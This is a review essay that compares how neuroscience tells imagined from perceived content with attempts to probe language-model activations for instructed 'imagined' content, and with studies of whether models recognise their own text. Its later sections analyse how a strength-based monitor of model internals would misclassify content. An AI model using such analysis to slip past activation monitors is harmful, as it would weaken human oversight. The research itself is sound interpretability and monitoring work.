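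For seen pictures, a decoder could tell faces from houses after 73 milliseconds, and its accuracy peaked near 90% at 153 milliseconds. For imagined pictures, it took 540 milliseconds from the cue, and accuracy peaked near 60% at 1,073 milliseconds.

Part of this delay probably has little to do with imagery itself. Participants had to read the cue, remember which picture it referred to and then form the image, while seeing a picture on a screen requires none of this. The 540 milliseconds also depends on the decoder. In the same recordings, decoders trained on seen pictures instead of imagined ones could identify the imagined category from about 350 milliseconds, perhaps because seen pictures gave cleaner training data. Since changing the training set moves the measured start of imagery by about 190 milliseconds, that start time can't be a very precise sign of imagery.

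In *Visual Imagery and Perception Share Neural Representations in the Alpha Frequency Band* (Xie, Kaiser and Cichy, 2020), 38 people looked at pictures of twelve objects or imagined the objects after hearing their names. The researchers split the EEG into frequency bands before decoding. All the bands contained information about the objects in both conditions, but decoders transferred between seeing and imagining only in the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second). The shared patterns occurred from 200 to 660 milliseconds after a picture appeared and from 600 to 2,280 milliseconds after the start of a spoken word. Xie and colleagues found no shared patterns in the broadband signal, although Robinson and colleagues had found them in broadband signals for dots. Xie and colleagues point out that participants had 2.5 seconds to imagine an object but only half a second to see it, which may have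 affected the timing.

Scrivener, Teed and Silson (2025), in *Visual imagery of familiar people and places in category selective cortex*, report that imagery decoding began between 540 and 1,000 milliseconds in earlier work, and think that differences in design and analysis probably explain much of the variation between studies. In their own study, they could decode imagery in twelve people who pictured friends and places from photographs the participants had supplied.

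Imagery isn't always decodable. In *Decoding Images in the Mind's Eye* (2019), Shatek, Grootswagers and colleagues showed 16 people a sequence of four pictures, two of Santa Claus and two of the Sydney Harbour Bridge. Participants then saw a number from 1 to 4 indicating which picture to imagine, and clicked a mouse once they had it in mind. Afterwards they chose the right picture 92% of the time from a set that included mirror images, so they knew what to imagine. The researchers could decode the category of the seen pictures from 88 milliseconds. For imagined pictures, decoding was not above chance in any participant at any moment, whether they measured time from the number or from the click.

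The clicks came 3.2 seconds after the number on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 seconds, so the timing of imagery relative to the number varied a lot. Measuring from the click should have reduced this problem, but decoding still failed, probably largely because there was too little data. Four blocks of 24 sequences gave 96 imagined pictures per person, compared with about 1,400 imagined steps in Robinson and colleagues' experiment. Shatek and colleagues also suggest that the complexity of the pictures, the task and differences between people may have mattered.

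### When people know what is coming

In these experiments, time was measured from the cue that told people what to imagine. Robinson and colleagues' participants knew the next position at least one step ahead, and their imagined positions matched perception best around the time of the tone. If we measure from the previous tone instead, the same peak comes at about 600 milliseconds, close to the 540 milliseconds for faces and houses. The similarity may be a coincidence, since participants could have worked out the position even earlier. But the same imagery can count as early or late depending on which event the analyst measures from.

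Expectation can also produce activity before a real stimulus appears, as the visible dots in the tracking task suggested. Sprague, Adam and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Kok, Mostert and de Lange, *Prior expectations induce prestimulus sensory templates*.

Across tasks, imagery doesn't seem to reuse the first stage of perception. Dijkstra and colleagues found that decoders trained on brain activity 90 milliseconds after a picture appeared couldn't decode imagery at any moment. Imagery overlapped with perception patterns from about 130 milliseconds after the picture appeared, less so around 210, and again from 300. For Robinson and colleagues' dots, the overlap started at about 120 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues' result of 200 milliseconds fits too, although the overlap seemed to start at 20 milliseconds when they used only the electrodes at the back of the head. That is too early to take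 literally. Measuring a rhythm of about ten cycles per second requires a window of at least a tenth of a second, so the analysis probably made later activity appear earlier.

Early-stage activity would thus be fairly good evidence that something had appeared on the screen. Its absence is less informative, because the first stage lasted only from about 70 to 120 milliseconds, and the response to a seen face would also lack it after that. Dijkstra and colleagues add that early patterns might occur during imagery but be too brief and variable to detect after averaging over trials.

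They also found that brain activity was more stable during imagery. Activity for seen pictures went through distinct stages, although it was fairly stable from 300 milliseconds onwards. In contrast, a decoder trained at one moment of imagery worked at most others, from the start. As with the imagined dots, simultaneous stages or variable timing could explain this. The task may also have encouraged people to form the whole image at once, because they had just seen the picture. A person who has to build up an unfamiliar scene might go through stages.

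### A threshold for reality

In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. None of them noticed the pictures. The experiment is hard to repeat with many trials per person because anyone who learns that real pictures may appear will start looking for them.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, got around this by recruiting many people online and testing each of them only once. Participants imagined a striped pattern with a particular tilt while they watched flickering noise, and rated how vivid the image was. On the last trial, a real pattern gradually emerged from the noise until it was barely detectable, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to it. The researchers then asked participants whether there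 had been a real pattern.

If the brain keeps imagined and perceived signals separate, it shouldn't matter whether the imagined and presented tilts match. If it discounts whatever the person intended to imagine, which would explain Perky's result, people should miss a matching pattern more often. If it adds the two signals together, they should detect a matching pattern more often. In the experiment, with about 270 participants, 41% judged the pattern real when its tilt matched the one they imagined, compared with 25% when it didn't. Those who judged the matching pattern real also rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid, averaging 3.12, compared with 2.16 for those who thought they had imagined it.

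Participants might have mistakenly rated the real pattern when asked about their imagery, so Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment with 339 people and no real pattern. People who wrongly reported one again gave higher vividness ratings than those who did not (2.8 against 2.29).

The model that fits these results best is quite simple. When the imagined and real patterns match, a person judges the experience to be real if

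p + i + noise > θ,

where p is the strength of the perceived signal, i that of the imagined signal and θ the reality threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a real pattern with a strength of 0.5 would not be enough, and neither would an image with a strength of 0.4, but together they would cross it. The total doesn't reveal how much came from the screen. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, an earlier paper by Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), fits this account. In three experiments, people were readier to report a faint pattern if they were imagining the same one, whether or not they expected it to appear.

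These experiments used barely visible patterns, which people are most likely to confuse with imagery. Even then, 59% of those shown a real, matching pattern thought they had imagined it. Most things people see are well above the threshold of visibility, and strength probably distinguishes them from imagery much better.

Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, looked for the combined signal with functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. Participants imagined patterns, with a real pattern sometimes present. According to Scientific American, participants rated their imagery as more vivid when a real pattern matched it. Their judgements of reality depended on the combined strength of imagined and perceived activity in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the brain's surface involved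 in recognising objects and faces. In *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination*, Dijkstra told Live Science that activity there predicted whether people thought a pattern was real, "irrespective of whether you see or imagine it". Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describe the result as evidence that higher brain regions monitor signals in the fusiform gyrus.

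Dijkstra and Fleming had already found a related pattern in a reanalysis of older fMRI data. Activity in several frontal areas and the insula increased both with the vividness of imagined pictures and with the visibility of real ones. A decoder that distinguished strong from weak experiences transferred between imagery and perception, though with only 52 to 53% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The brain thus seems to represent the strength of imagery and perception in partly the same way.

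These results are good evidence that people use strength to judge whether something is real. They are much weaker evidence that strength identifies the source, because fusiform activity predicted people's mistakes as well as their correct answers. An analyst who measured the combined signal perfectly and applied the same threshold would make many of the same mistakes.

### Weak, noisy or intermittent

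Robinson and colleagues used the height of profiles from an inverted encoding model to infer that the signal for imagined positions was weaker. Neuroscientists disagree about how to interpret such profiles. The dispute grew out of *Inverted encoding models of human population response conflate noise and neural tuning width*, in which Liu, Cable and Gardner (2017) tested the method on a question that animal research had already answered. A neuron that prefers a particular tilt responds less to a faint striped pattern than to a bold one, but it responds to the same range of tilts.

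Liu and colleagues showed six people patterns at eight different tilts, at contrasts of 20% and 80%, and reconstructed the profiles from fMRI. The profiles were much wider for the faint patterns, at about 50 degrees compared with 31 in one version of the analysis. This doesn't necessarily mean that the neurons had become less selective, because the researchers got the same widening in a simulation in which the neurons' selectivity stayed constant and only the size of their responses fell relative to the noise.

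The equations help to explain this. Suppose that the activity in the weaker condition is the same as in the stronger one, multiplied by a factor g below 1:

B = gRW + noise.

Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each contrast. Training on the weaker data gives weights of about gW, and inverting the model with those weights cancels g. Without noise, the weaker condition would therefore give exactly the same profile as the stronger one. But noise causes errors in the estimated weights, and these matter more when the signal is small. The errors make neighbouring channels especially hard to tell apart because their responses are similar, so the profile widens as the signal-to-noise ratio falls.

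Sprague, Adam and colleagues reply that the analyst should train one model on neutral data and use it for every condition. They compare using separate models to a ratio, which can change through its numerator or its denominator. With a single model, inverting gRW with the weights W gives gR, which keeps the difference in strength. Robinson and colleagues used a single model, trained on the random sequences. The table gives the average height of the profile in an idealised case with many trials, where 1 is the height for seen positions.

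| Imagined activity compared with seen activity | Model trained on seen positions | Model trained on imagined positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally strong on every trial | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter as strong on every trial, no noise | 0.25 | 1 |
| A quarter as strong on every trial, with noise | About 0.25 | Below 1, and wider |
| Equally strong, but on one trial in four, no noise | 0.25 | 1 |

Gardner and Liu object that the height of a profile has no natural unit. If the analyst gives the channels a maximum response of 42 instead of 1, the profile grows accordingly, although the brain activity is the same. They prefer to calculate how probable each stimulus is, given the activity. In *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*, Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019) answer with a simulation in which one condition produced 1.8 times as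 much neural activity as the other. The stronger condition had the higher profile with both ordinary and two-peaked channels.

But in the simulation they knew that the difference was one of strength, because they had built it in. An experimenter has to infer the cause from the lower profile, and in the table a model trained on seen positions gives 0.25 both for imagery that is always weak and for full-strength imagery on one trial in four. Dijkstra and colleagues favour variability as the explanation for their lower decoding accuracy in imagery, since imagining is less automatic than seeing. Single-trial profiles could in principle distinguish the two, because imagery that was always weak would give consistently low profiles, while intermittent imagery would give some high profiles and many flat ones. With EEG, the noise on a single trial would probably hide the difference.

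### Recordings from single neurons

EEG and fMRI combine the activity of many neurons, so a weaker signal could mean that each neuron responds less or that fewer neurons respond. Wadia, Reed and colleagues (2026) could investigate this directly in *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex* because they recorded from 714 individual neurons. The recordings came from 16 people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures.

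The researchers used AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to describe each picture as a list of features. For most of the neurons that responded selectively to the pictures, the response was roughly

r = a · f + c,

where f is the list of features, a is the direction in feature space that the neuron prefers, called its axis, and c is a constant. The further a picture lies along the axis, the more the neuron fires. Differences at right angles to the axis have hardly any effect.

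Six of the patients later imagined some of the objects while the researchers recorded 107 of these tuned neurons. Forty-three of the neurons (40%) became active again, and their responses followed the same axes as during viewing. The researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects from the activity. In *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) think 40% is probably a lower bound on the overlap, partly because the measurements are noisy.

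Wadia and colleagues describe the mean responses to seen and imagined objects as "comparable". In Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026), Wadia went a little further, saying the neurons "reactivated with roughly equal strength". That remark only concerns neurons that reactivated, so it may not conflict with the idea that imagery is weak. In a doctoral thesis on an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, Wadia counted a neuron as active during imagery if its average firing rate for any object was more than two standard deviations above baseline, or if its firing differed significantly between objects. If the published study used a similar rule, it would tend to leave out the neurons with the weakest responses, which would raise the average.

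The thesis also measured responses over half a second for viewing but five seconds for imagery, so a strong but brief response during imagery would have looked weak, making equal strength harder to find. All four patients who completed a questionnaire had exceptionally vivid imagery, and the fifth was a visual artist who reported very clear mental images. Wadia acknowledges that the results might apply only to people like them.

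The scalp signal could be weaker during imagery even if the neurons that respond do so as strongly as during viewing. If 40% of the tuned neurons responded at full strength and the others stayed silent, their combined response would be about 40% as large as during viewing. This estimate leaves out the neurons that Wadia and colleagues found to fire only during imagery, but it shows how having fewer active neurons could produce a large difference in EEG amplitude.

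The researchers could still easily tell whether a patient was viewing or imagining an object. Fleming and Dijkstra note that a decoder needed only a small number of neurons to do this, and that it is unclear what information it used. It may have relied on which neurons were active, since some fired only during viewing and others only during imagery. That would distinguish the two without depending on overall strength. But the patients viewed the objects with their eyes open and imagined them with their eyes closed, so the decoder might have picked up effects of that difference instead. Researchers could test this by asking people to imagine objects with their eyes open and checking whether the same decoder still works.

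### Why one cue may not be enough

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue that neither sensory richness nor top-down control separates imagination from perception in every case. They start from what imagination is used for, such as working out whether a couch will fit through a door, which requires imagining its shape but not its colour. If imagination always left out unneeded details like colour, the brain could treat their presence as proof that the couch was real.

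However, some uses of imagination need detail. After food poisoning, it helps to avoid other foods that look or taste similar, which requires simulating their look and taste fairly exactly. People may also imagine the colour of the couch even though it doesn't matter. Richness is therefore graded evidence, and the brain would still need a threshold for what is rich enough.

A signal of deliberate, top-down control could mark an image as imagined, since people often imagine things on purpose, but there are exceptions in both directions. Images also come to mind involuntarily, and Dijkstra and Fleming point out that people generally don't mistake these for reality either. Top-down control also affects the perception of real objects when someone deliberately pays attention to them.

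Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea conclude that the brain needs a flexible process that combines several kinds of evidence and adjusts to the task, possibly in the prefrontal cortex. Their counterexamples are convincing against using richness or control alone, but don't rule out some other signal that occurs only in imagination, because top-down control is the only candidate they examine in detail. They also cite studies of the prefrontal cortex that found distinct codes for memory and perception alongside shared ones, and the distinct codes might carry information about the source.

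## The view that the method transfers to AI models

If an AI model represents "upper left" in the same way whether its input states that a dot is there or the model has to infer it, a probe trained on stated positions would also detect inferred ones. A researcher could then compare signal strength and location in the network between the two cases, much as Robinson and colleagues compared strength and timing. Nobody seems to have defended this view at length, so the case for it has to draw on experiments run for other reasons.

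One reason to expect a shared code is that it is efficient. A brain that reuses its perceptual system for imagining needs fewer neurons, and a transformer could benefit in a similar way. Its later layers have to use the dot's position to answer a question about it, whether the prompt stated the position or earlier layers derived it. If stated and derived positions are in the same format, the later layers only need to learn one way of using them.

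Some evidence suggests shared formats, at least between words and pictures. For each of 150 objects, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built one direction from a text request about the object and another from Gemma-3-27B's activations while it processed a picture of it. The text direction closest to each picture direction belonged to the same object for 4% of objects at layer 13, 33% at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53, compared with 0.7% for guessing. So a probe trained on pictures would probably transfer best in the later layers.

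The brain seems to be similar in this respect. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, reports that classifiers trained on seen stimuli transfer to imagined ones most reliably for high-level features. The review measures transfer as the share of above-chance accuracy that remains when the stimuli are imagined instead of seen, a measure that would also suit AI models. If a two-way decoder is right 80% of the time for seen objects and 56% for imagined ones, 6 of the 30 points above chance remain, or 20%. Probes often score close to 100% on shown content, so if a two-way probe scored 75% on imagined content, it would have lost about half of its above-chance accuracy.

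### Translating the experiment

In a text version of the EEG experiment, each step could be a short line that gives the dot's position and ends with a neutral word such as "tick" in place of the tone. The training prompts would list positions in random order. In the test prompts, the dot would move around the circle for six steps, and then the lines would contain only "tick". Each test prompt would end with a question about the dot's current position. The researcher would record the activations at "tick", because that word is the same on every line and can't itself reveal the position.

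| EEG experiment | Language model |
| --- | --- |
| Dots in random order | Stated positions in random order |
| Dots moving around the circle, then tones alone | Stated positions moving around the circle, then ticks alone |
| 64 voltages every 4 milliseconds | Thousands of activations at every layer and token position |
| Decoder trained at one moment and tested at all others | Probe trained at one layer and tested at all others |
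| Height of the encoding model's profile | Size of the activations' component along a position's direction |
| 50% chance for each pair of positions | The same, with equal numbers of each position |

Random order probably matters even more here than it did for people, because language models are trained to predict what comes next. Using exactly six visible steps also helps, because every position then appears once in the prompt, and a probe that only detected which positions had appeared would not favour the right one.

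The model must also not write the positions down as it goes. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave language models an imagery task in words: imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, attach a J to the bottom, and say what it looks like (an umbrella). The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 3.65 out of 5 on average, and 100 people averaged 2.85. But GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.04 at minimum reasoning effort, which suggests that it solved much of the task in written reasoning. A probe that found a "rotated D" afterwards might therefore only be detecting text the model had already written. In the translated experiment, the ticks are already in the prompt and the model writes nothing until the final question.

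A version with pictures also looks feasible, at least for seen positions. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes linear classifiers, trained on 50,000 images, that predicted where in the picture each image token came from. Within the language-model part of the networks, they worked best around layer 12 for LLaVA-7B and layer 7 for InternVL3.5-8B. But these classifiers located pieces of the picture rather than objects. Every piece has a location whether or not it contains a dot, so the experiment would need a probe for the dot itself.

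*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) has already applied time generalisation to layers, using Greek sentences. Decoders trained at one middle layer generally worked at other middle layers, but transfer between late and early layers fell below chance, meaning the decoders tended to give the opposite answer. The decoders' coefficients changed sign in the late layers, so the network apparently reused a direction with its meaning reversed. Robinson and colleagues also found some below-chance decoding, about 800 to 1,000 milliseconds after a dot, but they attribute it to the next dot in the sequence. Below-chance decoding can therefore have different causes in a brain and in a network.

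Strength is also hard to compare across layers, because the scale changes. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that in Gemma-3-27B, the average length of a concept's direction before rescaling grew from 289 at layer 21 to 5,784 at layer 41, while the activations became only about three times as long. A concept may therefore look twenty times stronger at layer 41 just because the numbers in that layer are larger. Comparing shown and imagined content at the same layer avoids this problem.

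### What is easier with a network

Researchers can record a model's activations exactly and repeat a run exactly, so they can easily isolate a cause. If they change one word of the prompt, any difference in the activations beyond small rounding errors comes from that word. Unlike EEG recordings, activations aren't affected by eye movements or by differences between runs in when the image forms. The remaining variation is between prompts and between words, and researchers can measure it by changing them.

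The biggest advantage of studying AI models is that researchers can change the activations and observe the effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a set of activations makes a model more likely to say, now or later, averaged over many texts. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one and left the rest of the activations alone, the model answered "rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers in 88% of trials.

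The same paper shows why decoding alone isn't enough. The researchers took the usual kind of concept direction, built from requests such as "Tell me about soccer", and split it into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part made up only 6 to 7% of the direction's variance, but swapping it put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A probe could therefore score well using activity that has very little to do with what the model is ready to report. A swap would expose this, but nobody can do the equivalent with an EEG recording.

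### Telling a model what to think about

Most of the relevant evidence comes from telling a model to imagine something. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a comparison condition, Lindsey told them not to think about the word. Lindsey measured how closely the activations at each word of the copied sentence aligned with the direction for "aquariums", using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Lindsey used the directions for other words as a baseline.

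In every model, the average alignment was higher for "think" than for "don't think", and most models were above the baseline even for "don't think". The gap typically appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank near the end. In recent models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the alignment returned to the baseline by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models some of it remained. The alignment also peaked sharply at some words of the sentence, with no obvious pattern. Averaging over the sentence could therefore make strong but intermittent content look weak, as averaging over trials can in EEG.

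The experiment needs a fixed sentence for the model to copy. A model told to think about aquariums while writing freely would probably write about fish, and its activations would then represent aquariums because it was processing that text. When the copied words are identical in both conditions, they can't explain a difference in the activations.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues repeated the test with pictures in November 2026. Gemma-3-27B received a photo of one object, such as a zebra, and produced the sentence "This is a photo of a zebra". The prompt also included an instruction to imagine a second object, an instruction not to think about that object, or no extra instruction. At layers 37 to 61, alignment with the second object's text direction was higher under "imagine" than under "do not think" for 95 to 99% of the 150 objects. With directions built from pictures, the figure was 85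 to 93% at layers 37 to 53. For an unrelated object it was only 35 to 59%, so the instruction didn't simply raise alignment with every object.

The result for picture directions is more interesting for the transfer view because those directions come from activations that real pictures produced. An instruction in words moved the model's activations towards them. This is roughly like training a decoder on seen dots and testing it on imagined ones.

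However, these percentages only count the objects for which one alignment was higher than the other, and because the measurements are nearly free of noise, even a tiny difference counts. They also come from comparing two runs with the same object and different instructions, whereas someone monitoring a model has only one run. The experiment didn't test how accurately imagined objects can be detected from a single run, and 95% accuracy at that would be a much stronger result.

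Both instructions also name the object, so comparing "imagine a dog" with no instruction does not separate the effect of the instruction from that of the word "dog". Comparing "imagine a dog" with "do not think about a dog" is better, because both prompts contain the word. But the difference could come from "imagine" strengthening the dog content or from "do not" weakening it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied this weakening in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They trained linear probes for concepts on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, then applied them to prompts that mentioned a concept, told the model to avoid it, or left it out. At the last token of the prompt, a forbidden concept was easier to detect than an absent one, especially in roughly the first four layers. In later layers, the signal faded for forbidden concepts but stayed high for concepts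 that the prompt simply mentioned. Telling the model to avoid a concept therefore does seem to weaken it in the later layers, where Lindsey, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, found their gaps.

Lindsey also tried prompts such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", followed by the request to write the sentence. The gap was much smaller or disappeared, so a positive or negative phrase around the word isn't enough to produce the gap. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that just mentioning a concept can bring it to the top of the lens almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The instruction probably has a real effect, but much of the "imagined" signal may come from the mention. Future experiments should include a neutral mention and a prompt that leaves the word out.

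An arithmetic task in the same paper avoids the problem. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the rest of "crookedly". Neither nine nor seven was in the prompt or the sentence, so the model had to derive them, as Robinson and colleagues' participants had to derive the next position. The numbers also appeared in the order of the calculation. The target appeared in the lens on a substantial fraction of trials, more often in larger models, and almost never without an instruction.

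This is probably the best evidence that researchers can read internally generated content from a model with directions that weren't fitted to imagery. To compare it with stimulus-driven content, the researchers would still need to state "seven" in the prompt and measure at the same point in "crookedly". That would show whether a stated seven is stronger there or appears in earlier layers.

### The nearest thing to the full design

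No study seems to have run the whole EEG design (random training sequences, predictable test sequences, and a comparison of strength and timing) on an AI model. The closest is *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), which studies hidden objects rather than instructed imagery. The paper tests V-JEPA 2, a video model. Its encoder computes representations of the parts of a video it receives, and its predictor estimates the representations of the parts the encoder doesn't receive.

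In their artificial videos, a ball moves along a row at constant speed, and the strip it moves through is hidden from a certain moment on. For each later moment, the researchers trained a probe on the encoder's representation of the same strip when visible, with and without the ball. These probes were 98 to 100% accurate on new scenes. The researchers then applied them unchanged to the predictor's output for the hidden strip. This is cross-decoding from shown to anticipated content, in steps of about a quarter of a second.

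It mostly failed. In one of the model's three sizes, the probe found the moving ball in 68% of scenes in the first step, 22% in the second, 8% in the third and none after one second. In control videos that never contained a ball, it found one 0% of the time at every step. The control is the right baseline because a model with no memory of the ball would fill the strip with background, and the probe would then answer "absent" nearly every time. A 50% baseline would suit a symmetrical choice, such as deciding between two positions.

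But the predictor's output still contained information about the ball. Xie and Alanwar also measured how far the output lay along the line from "ball absent" (0) to "ball present" (1). Half a second after the ball disappeared, the average was 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball. Copying the last view of the ball would have given 0.87. The output therefore represented the anticipated ball at well under half the strength of a shown one, and the probe missed it because its boundary for detecting a ball was higher. A new probe, trained on the predictor's output, could almost perfectly distinguish scenes with a hidden ball from scenes without one.

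This result gives the transfer view mixed support. The weaker signal along a shared direction resembles what Robinson and colleagues found for imagined dots. But a researcher using only a probe trained on shown balls would have concluded that the model kept no information about the hidden ball. The result also depends on training. After the predictor was trained for three thousand more steps on artificial scenes with balls in boxes, its output for a ball hidden in a moving box was closer to "present" in every scene, up from at most 5% of scenes. So there may be no general answer to whether AI models use one code for shown and anticipated content.

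Xie and Alanwar's experiment also lacks the random sequences. Its probes learned from balls on the same predictable paths used in the test, and they detected whether the ball was present, not which of several positions it was in. Adding balls that appear in random places would be a fairly small change.

### Judging the source from strength

Suppose the method does transfer and imagined content is reliably weaker. A monitor could then measure how far a model's activations extend along the direction for "dog", for example, and use a cutoff to decide whether the dog was shown or imagined. In an invented example, clearly shown content averages 4.0 along its direction and imagined content averages 1.2. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.0. The natural cutoff is 2.6, halfway between the two averages.

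| Content | Average | Labelled "imagined" | Labelled "imagined" after averaging four independent measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly shown | 4.0 | 8% | 0.3% |
| Imagined | 1.2 | 92% | 99.7% |
| Faintly shown | 1.2 | 92% | 99.7% |

Each average is 1.4 standard deviations from the cutoff, so the monitor misclassifies about 8% of both clearly shown and imagined content. That might be good enough for some purposes, but the monitor could do much worse on content the model received and represents only weakly, such as a dog in the corner of a photo or a word from much earlier in a conversation. If that content also averages 1.2, the monitor labels it imagined 92% of the time.

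More precise measurement makes this problem worse. Averaging four independent measurements, for example from differently worded prompts, halves the standard deviation. The monitor then makes almost no mistakes on the two kinds of content it was designed for, but labels nearly all the faintly shown content as imagined. Moving the cutoff can't separate imagined from faintly shown content, because the two have the same distribution. Recording every activation therefore doesn't help if the monitor measures only strength.

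The monitor also has to detect the imagined content first. If activations with no dog content average 0, again with a standard deviation of 1.0, the halfway cutoff between "absent" and "imagined" is 0.6, and the monitor misclassifies 27% of each.

A defender of the transfer view would add a second cue, which is the layers where the content appears. A dog in the corner of a photo might be represented weakly but from the early layers on, while an imagined dog might appear only in the second half of the network, where Lindsey's gap appeared. That would separate the two even if they were equally strong. Whether the cue would work for a word from earlier in the conversation is less clear, since attention can bring that word to the current position in a middle layer, where an imagined word might also first appear.

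## The view that models carry a separate signal of their own authorship

The activations might still carry a signal of who wrote the text the model is processing, even if strength and layer can't separate an imagined word from one earlier in the conversation. On this second view, the model processes its own sentences differently from sentences written by others, whatever they are about.

Most of the evidence comes from Asvin G. and Lindsey, who start from how models are trained. During pretraining, a model only predicts other people's text, so it gains nothing from recognising its own. Once it works as an assistant, each token it writes becomes part of its next input. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked at how confident a model's predictions are to find out whether it then treats its own text differently.

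### Entropy and surprise

While surprise depends on which token arrives, entropy measures how uncertain the model was beforehand. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability p of each possible token by the surprise it would cause, −ln p, and adds up the products:

H = −Σ p ln p

Both quantities are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Entropy is the average surprise when the model draws the next token from its own probabilities.

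Suppose a model gives "soup" a probability of 90% and "stew" 10%. The surprise is 0.11 if the next word is "soup" and 2.30 if it is "stew", and the entropy is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33. The table shows what happens if three writers fill in this word many times.

| Writer | Share of "soup" | Average surprise | Difference from the entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 90% | 0.33 | 0 |
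| Someone who uses both words equally often | 50% | 1.20 | +0.88 |
| Someone who always writes "soup" | 100% | 0.11 | −0.22 |

The second writer surprises the model much more than its own choices do, but the third, who is very conventional, surprises it less.

### Models reading each other's answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey report that output entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. A model choosing between two tokens has an entropy of 0.02 when it gives one of them a probability of 99.7%, while 1.74 is like an even choice between five or six tokens. But the texts differed in more than authorship, since only the replies were in chat format and web pages are a different kind of writing.

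A second comparison removes these differences. Llama and four other chat models answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Llama then processed all the answers, placed in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or outside any chat format. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama, which had only been pretrained, showed almost no difference in entropy between answers from different models.

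To test whether Llama's answers were simply easier for any model to predict, the researchers had all five models process one another's answers in the assistant's turn. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, whereas all five would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's if those were just easier.

The effect in these controlled comparisons is much smaller than the medians suggest. It was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with around 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models with around 2 billion. Most of the gap between 0.02 and 1.74 therefore probably comes from the format and the kind of text. The paper's abstract says the three- to fourfold difference holds across size classes, which is hard to reconcile with the result for the smallest models unless that ratio also reflects format.

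### How training produces the effect

OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, is useful here because its developers released versions from several stages of training. The base version had about the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, entropy was lower on its own text in the assistant's turn but higher in the other two formats. After direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, it was lower in all three formats. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then widened the gap.

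The first two of these stages were surprisingly enough on their own, since neither requires the model to train on text it has just written. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that fine-tuning may make the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so that more of the tokens there have low surprise, which in turn makes its next predictions more confident. Base models already show this second effect. When the researchers had the base version of Llama write at a low temperature, a setting that favours its most likely tokens, its entropy fell as the text went on. If this explanation is right, a model can have low entropy on its own text without a separate step in which it identifies the author.

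The model's persona matters too. When the researchers told all five models to write and read as pirates, or as scientists, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. In a test of Llama alone, with eight personas, entropy was lower when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. Whether text is a model's own thus seems to be a matter of degree, with the default assistant's text at one end.

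### What the activations contain

The evidence so far places the signal in the model's output probabilities. To test whether the activations carry it too, Asvin G. and Lindsey grouped Llama's layer 21 activations by the surprise of the incoming token and averaged each group. They did the same for several measures of entropy. In each case, the averages formed an orderly curve from low to high.

They then compared the curves for the model's own text with those for other text. In the most informative test, the same chat model processed conversations in the same format, with assistant turns written either by itself or by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The two sets of curves lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces. A decoder that reads surprise from the model's own text would therefore probably fail on other text, much as the decoder for making gestures failed when people only watched them. However, the direction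 in which the activations vary would itself indicate whose text the model is processing.

This is probably the best evidence for the second view, but it has two weaknesses. Qwen-2.5-3B is a small model, so its replies may have differed from Llama's in quality and style as well as authorship. The curves are also averages over many tokens, but a monitor would have to judge a single reply.

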